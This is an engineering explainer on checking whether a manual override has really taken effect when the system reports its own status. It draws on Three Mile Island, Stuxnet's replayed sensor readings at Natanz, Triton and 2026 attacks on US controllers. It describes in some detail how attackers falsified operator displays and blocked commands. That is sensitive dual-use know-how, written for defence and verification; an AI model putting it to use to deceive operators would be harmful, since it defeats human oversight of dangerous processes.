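# How to verify that a manual override is in effect when the system reports its own status

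## What a working override is, and why a status report may not show it

A manual override is a human action meant to replace or stop what an automated system is doing. Nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft, ships and autonomous software all have them. The override may be a valve wheel, a guarded switch or a typed command. The person using it often cannot see the equipment and learns the result from a light or a screen. In many installations, what the light or screen shows is a self-reported status, meaning that it is produced or passed on by the system the person is trying to override. This status may be accurate, but it can look the same whether the override worked or failed.

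### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

A much-studied case is the accident of 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. At 4:00:36 a.m., the pumps feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators began to stop. The steam generators then removed less heat from the reactor, so its cooling water warmed and expanded, and its pressure rose. At 2,255 pounds per square inch, a relief valve opened as designed and let steam and water out through a drain pipe. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the fission. Pressure fell, and at 13 seconds it was low enough for the valve to close, but the valve stuck open.

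A light in the control room showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The light showed the commanded state (what the control system had told the valve to do), which the operators mistook for the actual state (what the valve was doing).

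Water kept escaping for two hours and 22 minutes. Two minutes in, two large emergency pumps started automatically and poured about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, a control room operator, shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute, because he took a rising water gauge to mean the system was nearly full. By the hundredth minute about 32,000 gallons had escaped, more than a third of the cooling system's capacity. Shortly after five o'clock the pumps that circulate water through the core began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators turned off two of them at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. By 6:15 the water had dropped below the top of the core.

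At 6:22 the crew closed the block valve, a backup valve on the same line, and the leak stopped. It remains unclear who thought of closing it. An engineer from the reactor's maker had asked on a conference call whether the block valve was shut. Frederick testified at one point that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, and at another that the operators could think of nothing else to do.

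Other readings had indicated all along that the valve was open. The most direct was the temperature of the pipe that carried the valve's discharge to a drain tank. One emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. But the pipe usually ran hot because the relief valve or one of its neighbours leaked slightly. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had found about 198°F in the logs and remembered readings just over 200°F, so neither threshold could reliably distinguish an open valve from the usual leak. Zewe recalled figures around 230°F that morning and attributed them to residual heat from steam that had passed through when the valve lifted. That was a reasonable first guess, but it implied that the temperature should soon fall, and the recorded data reached 285°F.

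The drain tank filled and water ran into the containment building's sump, which set off an alarm at 4:11. Four minutes later a disc on the tank burst under the pressure. A colleague in another building telephoned to report more than six feet of water in the sump, and Frederick confirmed this on the control room computer. He did not know where the water came from and did not want to pump possibly radioactive water out of the containment building, so he recommended turning off the sump pumps. Nobody in the room traced the water to its source. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, a one-page summary for engineers, lists the tank's level indicator among the inadequate instrumentation. About a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes, and the other control room operator, Craig Faust, later said that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

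In *Root causes of the Three Mile Island accident*, Rosztoczy (2019), a former official of the US nuclear regulator, argues that any of several signs could have drawn the crew's attention to the stuck relief valve: the hot pipe, the water in the sump, high neutron readings, rising temperature and pressure in the containment building, and the shaking pumps. The article explains that none did because the reactor's designers had never analysed what a stuck relief valve would do to the plant, so the operators' training did not cover it or teach them what these signs meant.

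### Three conditions for an override in effect

The closing signal that failed at Three Mile Island was automatic. The manual override was the block valve, and the operators left it alone for more than two hours because a status light had given them no reason to touch it. Once someone does act, the override is in effect when three conditions hold together:

1. The human command reaches the actuator, the device that acts on the physical world, such as a valve, motor or breaker.
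2. The automation can no longer countermand it.
3. The process responds: the flow stops, the pressure changes, the machine slows down.

Between the person and the process there is usually a controller, the computer that reads sensors and drives actuators. In its simplest form the arrangement is a single line:

operator's switch → controller → actuator → process → sensor → controller → operator's display

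An override's fallback channel is the path from the switch to the equipment. Some fallback channels bypass the controller, as when a switch cuts the power to a motor directly. Others run through the same controller that reports the equipment's status, so if that controller is faulty, it can lose the command and still show it as carried out.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. A broken wire can stop the command before it reaches the valve. Or the valve closes as commanded, but the controller is still regulating a tank's level and reopens the valve a few seconds later. An operator who does not expect this has mode confusion, a false belief about what the automation is doing or which functions it still controls. Mode confusion is a familiar hazard in aircraft cockpits.

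The third condition failed at Three Mile Island within the first minute, in a different part of the plant. Three emergency pumps started automatically to send water to the steam generators, and 14 seconds into the accident an operator noted that they were running. They were, but no water got through because a closed valve blocked each of the two lines. Two lights on the panel correctly showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and no one knows why the operator missed the other. Faust found the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them. The delay did not significantly change the outcome, but the case shows that a running pump does not prove that water is flowing.

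According to Rosztoczy, the control room had no positive indication of the block valve's position either. But after 6:22, the crew could see reactor pressure rising, as it should when a large leak stops.

An override can meet all three conditions and still be unwise. When Frederick cut back the emergency pumps, the command got through and little water went into the reactor for a long time afterwards, which helped to uncover the core. Stopping a machine also doesn't always put it in a safe state, meaning one in which it can be left without causing harm. The control rods ended the fission almost at once, but radioactive decay in the fuel still gave off about 6% of the original heat, enough to wreck the core if nothing carried it away.

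### Where a false status comes from

The relief valve's light, for example, showed only the command sent to the valve, when the operators needed to know the valve's position. Marsh writes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy. Rosztoczy reports that relief valves had already failed to close seven times at plants from the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox. Nobody modified or replaced the valve in response. Instead, the plants got an indicator light driven by a closing signal. (Rosztoczy says the light was for the block valve, while the President's Commission says it was for the relief valve. On either account, it did not show whether a valve had closed.) Regulators began requiring direct indication of valve position only after the accident.

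People can also misinterpret an accurate status. The gauge that Frederick relied on measured the water level in the pressurizer, the tank with the relief valve at its top, and it correctly showed a high level. In normal operation, a high level there means the reactor as a whole has plenty of water, and instructors had told the operators always to go by it. With the valve open, the level was no longer a reliable guide to the total amount of water. Pressure fell until, about five and a half minutes in, the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the total amount of water shrank. A loop in the connecting pipe kept steam out of the pressurizer, which helped hold the level up. Because the tank looked full, the operators drained off still more water.

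The relief valve's light is a different problem from the pressurizer gauge, even though it correctly showed that the power was off. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, writes in its summary that instruments indicated a closed valve, which describes what the operators concluded from the panel rather than what the circuit measured. An operator who understood the gauge and compared it with the falling pressure could have learned that something was badly wrong. But no operator could have learned the valve's position from the light, however well they understood it, because the light had no connection to that position. Training can therefore help operators interpret the gauge, but showing them the valve's position requires a different sensor.

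A status signal can also be falsified, so that the display shows readings that are old or never came from the equipment. The Stuxnet malware did this at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by replay, which means showing old, genuine readings as if they were current. Better training is little help because the readings look normal, and a better sensor is little help if its signal passes through the compromised computer. Engineers can sometimes expose the deception with a test signal, a small deliberate change made to see whether the readings respond as they should.

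### How much a report of success is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes it possible to put a number on an indicator. For a display that shows "done" it reads:

chance of failure, given "done" = (chance of "done" if the override failed × prior chance of failure) ÷ (overall chance of "done")

The prior chance is the estimate before anyone looks at the display. If "done" is just as likely after a failure as after a success, the terms cancel and the estimate does not change. A report is evidence only to the extent that it would have been different if the override had failed.

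Suppose that 5% of overrides fail, and that a light shows "done" 99% of the time when the override works and 90% of the time when it fails. Out of 10,000 attempts, 9,500 work and 500 fail. The light shows "done" for 9,405 of the successes and 450 of the failures. An operator who sees "done" therefore faces a 450 in 9,855 chance that the override has failed, or about 4.6%, compared with 5% before checking the light.

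Over all 10,000 attempts, such a light is correct 94.6% of the time, while a sign that always reads "done" would be correct 95% of the time. People who work with the light will probably trust it anyway, because in their experience overrides work and the light shows "done". The light is useful on the rare occasions when it shows "not done", which happens in 95 of the successes and 50 of the failures. That reading raises the chance of failure from 5% to about one in three.

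Now we add a separate flow meter to the pipe. It shows "done" 98% of the time when the override works, slightly less often than the light does, and 2% of the time when the override fails. Of the 450 failures that the light missed, the meter misses only 9. Both show "done" for about 9,217 of the successes. When both show "done", the chance of failure is therefore 9 in 9,226, or about 0.1%. The meter alone would give nearly the same figure, so the light adds almost no information.

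This arithmetic assumes that the meter's errors are unrelated to the light's. The meter must therefore be an independent measurement, with a sensor, wiring, power and display that do not depend on the system under examination. Common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or falsifies several supposedly separate channels, undermines this independence. If, in one in ten of those 450 failures, the fault behind the false light also makes the meter show "done", the meter misses about 53 failures instead of 9. The chance of failure when both show "done" then rises to about 0.6%, six times the earlier figure. If the second display merely repeats the signal of the first, it adds no information, and the estimate stays at 4.6%.

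The same reasoning explains why some clues at Three Mile Island were easy to dismiss. A pipe that leaks in normal running and has just carried steam may well be hot even with the valve closed, so a moderately high temperature is weak evidence that the valve is open. Rising pressure in the containment building is much harder to explain with the valve closed. At Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, the same kind of valve stuck open in 1977. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, heard 23 minutes into the event that containment pressure was rising. He reasoned that only a major steam leak could cause that, realised where the leak had to be, and called for the block valve to be closed.

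At Three Mile Island the containment pressure also rose, and the operators responded by turning on cooling equipment and fans. Bayes' rule can only shift belief towards a possibility someone is considering. It also needs a sensible prior, and the seven earlier failures were a reason to set that prior higher. According to Rosztoczy, the failure rate at this maker's plants was more than ten times that of other reactor designs, yet the simulator used to train operators did not include a stuck valve.

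The 90% is the hardest figure in the worked example to obtain. Months of normal operation will reveal how often the light shows "done" after a success, but almost nothing about what it does after a failure, because failures are rare and a false "done" tends to hide them. One way to find out is a proof test, a planned test meant to expose faults that stay hidden until the equipment is needed. A quicker check is to trace the light's signal to its source. If the signal comes from the command alone, as at Three Mile Island, the light will show "done" whether or not the valve has moved.

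## Tracing how the status signal reaches the operator

The light at Three Mile Island hung on a single circuit, and a wiring diagram would have shown that the circuit never reached the valve's moving parts. In a newer plant, the word "closed" on a screen may have come through a sensor, two computers and a network, and the command to close may have used most of the same equipment. Tracing the signal therefore means drawing both routes and looking for what they share:

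1. Draw the command path, from the switch or screen the operator touches to the actuator, and on to the part that moves.
2. Draw the feedback path, from the sensor to the display. Begin with what the sensor physically touches, because a sensor labelled "valve position" may only count the turns of a motor.
3. Beside each component, write down what it depends on and who can change it. This covers power supplies, networks and the accounts that can alter a program or a setting.
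4. Mark everything that appears on both paths.
5. For every item on the drawing, marked or not, ask whether trouble there could stop the command and still leave the display showing success.

Step 3 is the easiest to skip, since an ordinary signal diagram leaves out accounts and often power supplies.

In an imaginary plant, an operator clicks "close" on a control room screen to shut a motorised valve on a cooling-water pipe. The command crosses the plant network to a controller, whose output card switches on a motor starter. The motor turns a gearbox, and a coupling connects the gearbox to the valve's stem. A switch inside the gearbox trips after the number of turns that should close the valve. Its signal goes to an input card on the same controller, into the controller's memory, and back over the same network to the same screen.

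| Item | Command path | Feedback path | Could it stop the command and still show "closed"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and its computer | yes | yes | Yes |
| Plant network | yes | yes | Yes, if someone alters the messages. A plain outage leaves the old status, "open" |
| Controller's program and memory | yes | yes | Yes |
| Engineering account that can change the program | yes | yes | Yes |
| Power supply for the input and output cards | yes | yes | Yes, if the circuit uses "no voltage" to mean "closed" |
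| Output card, motor starter and motor | yes | no | No. The switch never trips, so the screen shows "open" |
| Coupling between gearbox and stem | yes | no | Yes |
| Position switch | no | yes | Not alone. Something else must stop the command |

Six of the eight items can produce a false "closed", and all six except the coupling are on both paths. The switch sits on the motor's side of the coupling, so if the coupling snaps, the motor runs and trips the switch while the valve stays open. Similarly, at Three Mile Island, pumps were running but water was not flowing.

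Operators can often notice ordinary faults in the shared items. If the network fails, for instance, the screen still shows "open" after the operator has clicked "close". But someone who controls one of the shared computers can choose what the screen shows.

### Stuxnet's overpressure attack

The Stuxnet malware took over controllers of this kind. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed what it did from its code and Iranian television footage of its target, the Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet contained two different attacks. The earlier one falsified the readings and blocked the commands at the same time.

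Natanz enriched uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, grouped into cascades of 164. The centrifuges broke often. When one began to vibrate, three fast valves cut it off from its neighbours. If several were cut off close together, the gas pressure rose in the remaining machines, and an exhaust valve then let some gas out. One Siemens controller operated the valves and read the pressure sensors for up to six cascades (984 centrifuges). It also supplied the readings on the control room's screens. An "M" under an exhaust valve on those screens apparently stood for manual operation. Langner notes that "manual" meant an operator clicking a mouse in the control room, not moving the valve by hand. Manual commands therefore went through the controller as well.

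After infection, Stuxnet's code sat between the controller's normal program and its electrical inputs and outputs. It passed every signal through unchanged, sometimes for weeks, until conditions in the plant matched its trigger. An operator who tested a valve during that time would presumably have found it working. Then the code recorded 21 seconds of real sensor input and replayed them in a loop. The normal program kept running, but it was reading the recording, and its outputs no longer affected the valves. The screens and software alarms also received the recording, so they indicated normal operation.

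Meanwhile the code shut the isolation valves on most of the centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) counts 110 isolated machines out of 164 in each attacked cascade. The valves stayed open on the 24 machines where fresh gas entered, so gas kept flowing in. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis for the security company Symantec, that the code then waited until the pressure near the entry point exceeded five times its expected value or a time limit of up to about two hours ran out.

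Each stage of the cascade had a small pressure controller, with its own readout, that should have opened the stage's exhaust valve as the pressure rose. Langner assumes that Stuxnet changed the calibration of these controllers so that they treated any sensor signal as normal pressure. If so, an engineer who distrusted the screens and walked over to the readout would probably have seen a normal figure there too. The main controller could apparently change the pressure controllers' settings over a data link, even though the readout might look like a separate instrument on a signal diagram. Step 3 is meant to catch such links.

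The analyses also differ about some of the valves. Langner says the exhaust valves stayed shut during the attack, while McDonald and colleagues say the code opened most of the cascade's auxiliary valves for about three minutes near the end. The two accounts are compatible if the valves opened only after the pressure had built up. The Institute thinks most of these valves led to a dump line and suggests that opening them emptied the cascade.

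### A manual command during the attack

None of these analyses describes an operator at Natanz who tried to intervene, so what follows is inference. If an operator clicked to open an exhaust valve while the recording was playing, the click would reach the controller, and the normal program would set its output to "open". Stuxnet's code would not pass that output on, so the valve would stay shut.

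If the valve symbol on the operator's screen follows the program's output, it now changes to "open", and the override appears to have worked. If the symbol follows a position sensor, it keeps showing the recorded position, and the valve appears to be stuck. In both cases the pressure readings continue as before. An operator who knew how the readings should respond might have become suspicious, and test signals use the same idea.

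Symantec's work supports the central step of this inference. In its summary of findings, Symantec says the code prevents changes to the valves in case an operator alters settings during an attack. McDonald and colleagues describe an explicit block at the end of the cycle, when the code prevents any attempt to change a device's value for six minutes and 58 seconds. They also found that the code searched the plant's list of device labels for hand switches, hand valves, and the signals meaning "position open" and "position closed". It was therefore equipped to handle both commands to a valve and reports of its position.

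Most likely nobody would have clicked at all, because the screens gave no reason to.

### The rotor-speed attack did not replay readings

From 2009 the attackers instead changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors through smaller Siemens controllers, one for each cascade. Langner says this attack, unlike the earlier one, did not replay old readings, though many accounts of Stuxnet say it did. He calls this the most common technical misconception about the malware, and adds that the replay routine would not have worked on the smaller controller.

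The later attack suspended the controller's normal program, which, among other tasks, read the rotor speeds from the frequency converters (the power supplies that set those speeds) and stored them in memory. The stored values therefore stopped updating. A screen connected to the controller would have read that memory, not the converters, and so would have shown the speeds from just before the attack. Because a healthy rotor runs at a constant speed, an unchanging number would have looked normal. It is unclear whether Natanz displayed rotor speeds at all.

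The rotors normally turned at 63,000 revolutions per minute. In the first sequence, the code set their target speed to 84,600 for 15 minutes, including acceleration time. About a month later, it set the target to 120 and then back to normal, which took 50 minutes in all.

These figures describe the commanded state, which the rotors may not have reached. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, point out that 15 minutes may have been too short to reach the top speed, and that the slowdown may have lowered the rotors' normal speed of 1,064 revolutions per second by less than 200 before the attack ended. They add that the code switched off the converters' warnings, which should have alerted operators to a change of speed.

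Langner argues that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the attack if they had taken off their protective headsets. The sound would have reached them without passing through the controller. At least 164 machines slowing almost to a stop and speeding up again would noticeably change the noise. If Albright and colleagues are right about the slowdown, the change was smaller. But if the hum followed the rotors' speed, a drop of nearly 200 revolutions per second would still lower its pitch by more than three semitones, which most people can hear.

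Which checks would have worked depends on whether the readings were replayed or frozen. If the controller's normal program had advanced a counter on the screen every cycle, the counter would have stopped during the rotor-speed attack. During the overpressure attack it could have kept counting, because the normal program was still running, and the controller would have appeared to be working normally. An ordinary software crash could also leave a plausible but frozen number on any screen that reads stored values without showing their age. Langner expects that experienced engineers would eventually have noticed a control program stopping for up to an hour, but only if something had prompted them to investigate the rotor speeds.

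It is unclear how much damage either attack did. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation. But as many as a tenth of these machines broke in an ordinary year, and a badly made batch could also explain the losses. The researchers also could not confirm that Natanz used the types of frequency converter that the code looked for. According to Langner, no information exists on how many controllers were infected.

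There is even less evidence about the effects of the overpressure attack. In the plant's first phase, up to 20% of the centrifuges crashed. The Institute finds this roughly consistent with what the attack could have done, but also with incompetent operation. The evidence for what Stuxnet was built to do to readings and commands is much stronger, because analysts could read that from the code.

### Manipulation of view and manipulation of control

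ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, has a name for interference with each path. MITRE (2020), an American research organisation, extended the catalogue to industrial control systems. Its *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers interference with the information that reaches operators, who may then see a very different state from the one the process is in. *Manipulation of Control* (2020) covers interference with the process itself, for example through forged commands or changed set points.

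An attacker can manipulate a system's controls without falsifying its display. In Łódź, Poland, a student recorded the tram system's control signals and replayed them from a remote control. Four trams derailed, and the emergency stops injured twelve people. The entry describes no attempt to falsify anyone's display. Stuxnet is listed under both headings, which is the worst combination for someone relying on an override, because the command fails and the display hides the failure.

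The catalogue has less on how to detect such an attack. For manipulation of control, MITRE writes that no standard detection method exists. Both entries recommend checking data over a separate communication channel and protecting messages with digital signatures or similar codes. A signature can show which device sent a reading but not whether the reading is true. Signatures therefore help against someone on the network who forges readings, but they would not have exposed the false readings at Natanz, because the controller itself was sending them.

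### Triton and the safety controllers

Many plants have a second set of controllers used only to shut the process down when a reading leaves its safe range. Operators may depend on these safety controllers both as a check on the ordinary ones and as the fallback channel behind an emergency stop button. In 2017 attackers used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them. Some controllers went into their fail-safe state and shut the process down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. The attackers' ultimate aim is uncertain.

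If the safety controllers had kept running with an altered program, the plant could have operated normally for a long time without a working shutdown. *Inhibit Response Function (TA0107)*, a page by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that operators might not notice because protective functions are dormant most of the time, so their reporting can look fine even after someone has changed how they will respond to danger. The altered program might not be put to real use until someone presses the emergency stop button.

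Buying a separate safety system does not by itself make the two paths independent. MITRE notes that safety systems often consist of the same elements as ordinary control systems, and Langner adds that their extra reliability features, such as redundancy, were never meant to withstand a cyberattack. Duplicate processors protect a plant when one of them breaks, but if someone loads the same altered program into all of them, they will all produce the same wrong output. When tracing the paths, an engineer should therefore look for any computer, network or account that can change both the safety controllers and the ordinary ones.

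### Falsified displays in 2026

Attackers have recently altered operators' displays at American facilities too. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI and six other US agencies published in April and updated with new findings in July, describes attacks on controllers in water systems, energy and local government that their owners had left reachable from the internet. The attackers copied the controllers' programs, changed or deleted parts of them, and altered the data on operators' screens. Their changes also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning to the operators.

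At one site, the attackers loaded a program that kept the logic needed downstream but cancelled instructions that held the process within safe limits. Downstream equipment could therefore have gone on working as usual without that protection. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss. The advisory establishes that this group interfered with both control programs and displays, but it does not name these victims, list the false readings, or report any case of an operator trying an override and failing.

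Many plants are at risk. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports CISA's figure for July, which counts targeted systems, not falsified displays. The methods have also become harder to spot. In 2023 CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran, made its intrusions obvious by putting slogans on operators' screens. The group has since moved to faking the values that operators see, according to *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), which summarizes research by the security team Unit 42.

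Some controllers have a physical mode switch, and the agencies advise setting it to "run", which prevents remote changes to the program. A remote engineering account can then no longer reprogram the controller that both paths share in the path drawing. But the switch does not repair a display computer that someone has already altered. It also locks in whatever program is already on the controller, so the agencies recommend first comparing that program with a known good copy.

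That comparison also relies on a feedback path. According to McDonald and colleagues, Stuxnet replaced parts of the engineering software that handled communication with the controller. An engineer inspecting a controller from an infected computer could not be sure of seeing the program that was running. The comparison therefore needs a computer that the engineer has good reason to believe is clean.

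### Layouts that leave an override unverifiable

An override is unverifiable from a given set of displays if one fault, or one person with the right access, can defeat it while every one of those displays shows success. This is true of several common layouts:

- The status comes from the command, as it did for the relief valve's light at Three Mile Island.
- The command and all the feedback pass through one programmable controller. However good the valve's position sensor is, the controller can discard the command and replace the sensor's reading, as Stuxnet's code could at Natanz.
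- Several displays read the same source. A second screen, a stored log and an alarm list may all depend on one controller's memory.
- Separate controllers share a way in. If one engineering computer or account can reprogram both the ordinary and the safety controllers, an intruder there can falsify the reading and the check on it.
- The sensor sits before the point of failure. A switch on the motor's side of a coupling cannot reveal that the coupling has snapped, and a valve's position does not show whether a pipe further along is blocked.

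An override that cannot be verified from the control room may still be easy to verify at the equipment. On the imaginary cooling-water valve, a switch on the stem with its own wiring, power supply and lamp would show whether the valve had closed, even if the controller was falsifying its reports. Adding a second screen would not help the operator check this. The operator would still need to measure the flow to learn whether the water had stopped.

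## Measuring the result by a separate route

An engineer who distrusts the screen for the hypothetical cooling-water valve can add a current sensor on the motor's cable, a switch on the stem or a flow meter on the pipe. Each sensor measures a different point between the operator's click and the water, and it can miss faults beyond that point. Sensors closer to the water can detect more faults, but they usually respond later, and more things besides the valve can affect their readings.

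### Five places to take a reading

The table lists evidence that an override has worked, from weakest to strongest. The response times and costs are approximate and assume a valve or motor of ordinary size.

| What to measure | Failures it misses | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command sent | Anything beyond the controller's output, such as a broken wire, a dead motor or a stuck valve | Immediate | Almost none, because the controller already records it |
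| Current at the actuator | A snapped coupling, or a valve that does not seal | Under a second | Low. Some sensors clip around the cable |
| Position of the moving part | A blocked pipe, or a second route for the flow | Seconds, while the part travels | Moderate. The sensor needs wiring and regular adjustment |
| Flow or speed | A wrong setting on idle equipment, or another pipe that still feeds the process | Seconds | Moderate to high. Some meters require a cut in the pipe |
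| Effect on the process | A failed override, if something else produces the same effect | Seconds to hours | Often low for the instrument, higher for the analysis behind it |

A record of the command, like the relief valve's light at Three Mile Island, doesn't show whether the equipment beyond the controller responded. It may not even show that the operator completed the command. In January 1982, a turbine-driven backup pump failed to start at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee. The pump's steam valve had shut during an earlier trip (a protective shutdown). To reset the valve, an operator had to hold a switch for ten seconds. *Events Involving Undetected Unavailability of the Turbine Driven AFW Train* (Trager, 1984) reports that the operator had apparently let go too early, and that nothing in the control room showed whether the valve's latch had engaged.

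Current at the actuator shows that power reached the motor. A motor with a snapped coupling still draws current, but less than one pressing a valve into its seat, so a trace of the current over the whole stroke gives more evidence than a lamp that lights whenever current flows. The reading is most useful when the override works by cutting power, because zero current then means the motor has stopped driving, although a heavy rotor may coast for minutes and a hanging load can still fall. Power meters at AI data centres take the same kind of reading for a whole building.

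*Position Indication Circuitry*, a training text on valve instruments, lists four types of position sensor. Limit switches and reed switches only show whether the valve is open or closed. Potentiometers and linear variable differential transformers give a reading that changes as the stem moves, so they can also show when a valve has stuck halfway.

Flow through a valve can be easy to detect by sound. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* reports tests on six types of relief and safety valve under simulated plant conditions. The noise of steam escaping through an open valve was 100 to 1,000 times greater than the level with the valve shut, depending on the type. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, notes that technicians attach the sensors to the outside of the valve or its piping, so nobody has to cut the pipe and a broken sensor cannot jam the valve. Temperature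 readings distinguish open from shut less clearly on a pipe that always runs warm.

The operator ultimately cares about the override's effect on the process, but other causes can produce the same effect. The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1998), written for the department's own facilities, gives two examples. Voltage on a circuit does not prove that a particular breaker is closed if another supply can feed the circuit, and flow and pressure do not necessarily prove that a valve is fully open. The department therefore recommends combining process readings with a physical check of the component whenever possible.

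NUREG-0737, the NRC's list of requirements drawn from the Three Mile Island accident, called for an unambiguous indication that a reactor core was losing its cooling. The indication had to reveal poor cooling whether pumps were pushing a mixture of steam and water through the core or still water was boiling away. It also had to give advance warning, and no unrelated event could trigger it. A plant could combine instruments to achieve this, such as a water-level gauge and temperature sensors at the core's exit. Any process reading meant to confirm an override should likewise change whenever the override fails and for no other reason, though few single instruments do both.

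Flow and process readings are also useful only when the process is running. The steam valve of a backup pump may go weeks with no steam passing through it, and during that time the flow is zero whether the valve is ready or has tripped. For idle equipment, position may be the only useful measurement.

### A position switch that was wrong for eight days

Salem, a nuclear plant in New Jersey, had a position switch on a valve of this kind. On 3 August 1983, during maintenance and testing, someone in the control room apparently pressed "trip" instead of "stop" when taking the first reactor's steam-driven backup pump out of service. The valve tripped and cut off steam to the pump, but the position switch was out of adjustment and did not turn on the "trip" light. On 11 August, the water in a steam generator ran low and the automatic system signaled the pump to start, but it did not. Electric pumps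 were available, so Trager rated the safety significance as minor. The steam-driven pump had been unavailable for eight days, five more than the plant's operating rules allowed.

This fault was hard to notice because Salem's panel had a light for "tripped" but none for "latched", the ready state. A dark panel could mean either a ready valve or a broken sensor. If a light had stayed on only while a switch confirmed the latched state, most broken wires and misadjusted switches would have turned it off, and somebody might have asked why. The plant requested such a light and had staff look at the valve every day in the meantime, but the change was still incomplete nine months later.

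Ginna, in New York State, had a light for the ready state, but it was also wrong. In December 1983 a worker apparently bumped the valve's trip lever. Insulation debris in the linkage kept the valve from moving far enough to operate its limit switch, so the red "latched" light stayed on and the green "closed" light stayed off. Both lights took their signal from that switch, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. An operator found the tripped valve on a routine walk through the plant.

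At San Onofre, in California, staff could reset the turbine's overspeed trip without resetting the steam valve, and nothing in the control room then showed that the valve was still shut.

The control room's indicators revealed only one of the five events that Trager reviewed, which included Sequoyah's. In that case, an operator at Salem's second reactor noticed a trip light about an hour after a test. In three of the others, the staff learned of the problem when the pump failed to start. Trager selected the events because a pump had been unavailable, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for position switches. They do suggest that the budget for a switch should include its maintenance. The corrective actions after Salem's failure included regular adjustment and testing of the limit switches.

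### Keeping the reading separate

The simplest case is the switch on the cooling-water valve's stem, with its own wiring and lamp. If closing the valve completes the lamp's circuit, a broken wire or failed supply leaves the lamp dark instead of falsely indicating "closed".

If an override cuts power through a relay (an electrically operated switch), the relay can provide evidence that it has done so. One contact carries the motor's current and another signals whether the relay has released. In an ordinary relay, the power contact can weld shut while the signalling contact springs back and indicates "off". In a safety relay, a rigid mechanical link joins the contacts, so a welded power contact stops the signalling contact from moving to "off". The signal still does not show whether a second supply is powering the motor or whether the machine is coasting. It also is not independent if it reaches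 the operator only through the suspect controller.

A person can also read a gauge at the equipment. A simple pressure gauge contains a curved metal tube that straightens as pressure rises, and it needs neither power nor a network. DOE says staff should always make independent checks at the equipment unless radiation or another hazard prevents it. In its guide, DOE warns that faults in control room lights have gone undetected for a significant time, and it does not accept having these lights as a reason to skip the check.

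For a hand-operated valve, DOE's preferred check is to try to turn it towards closed. An open valve will turn slightly, and the checker then puts it back, but a closed one will not move. The checker never tries to turn the valve towards open, because even a slight opening could pressurise the next pipe or release something hazardous. DOE does not consider stem height a reliable indicator by itself, and a pointer on the valve may be wrong after maintenance or normal use.

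These visits take time. After the pump failures, Sequoyah and San Onofre had someone check the valve once per shift, which is often enough for a standby pump but far too seldom for rising pressure. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications (BWR) Section 4.5.1* (1986) records that the Susquehanna plant used control room lights instead of local indication for its periodic check of emergency cooling valves. Even a local readout may not be independent, as happened with the pressure controllers at Natanz.

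When people need the reading far from the sensor, sending it over a network can put it back on a path shared with the system being checked. A one-way data link removes part of that problem. In a common design, an optical fibre runs from a light source on the protected side, which has no detector, to a detector on the other side, which has no light source. Data can leave the protected side but nothing can come back over the link, whatever software is running at either end. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for the agency's reviewers of digital safety systems, mentions a one-way hardware device as an acceptable way to block unauthorised electronic access.

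The one-way link protects the sender from intruders on the receiving side, but a controller with an altered program can still send false readings through it, so the independent sensor should feed the link directly. Because the receiver cannot request lost messages, each reading needs a timestamp or sequence number, and the display should go blank when new readings stop. An override command cannot travel back through the link, so the manual control needs its own path.

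Raw-signal monitoring uses a sensor that the plant already has. Many industrial sensors send a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes along a pair of wires. An electrically isolated monitor on those wires receives the signal before the controller can change it. At Natanz, a monitor on the pressure sensors' wires could have displayed the real pressure while the main controller replayed its recording. The monitor would have had to be connected ahead of the small pressure controllers, because the attackers may have changed those controllers' calibration. Raw-signal monitoring does not protect against a bad sensor, however. Salem's misadjusted switch would have sent the same wrong signal to the monitor.

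Engineers can also measure the controller's power consumption. A processor's consumption varies with the instructions it executes, so a changed program may produce a different pattern. To detect this, engineers need a recording made when the program was known to be good, and a new one after every legitimate update. A changed pattern is a reason to inspect the controller, but it doesn't show whether the valve has closed.

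### What the nuclear rules require

The NRC began with instruments that plants already had. Its *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), issued 17 days after the Three Mile Island accident, told owners of Westinghouse reactors to instruct operators not to base decisions on one indication when others could confirm it. Owners had to identify the readings that could reveal an open relief valve, such as the temperature of its discharge pipe or the pressure in the tank receiving the discharge. They also had to have procedures directing operators to close the block valve if the relief valve stayed open after pressure fell below its normal closing point.

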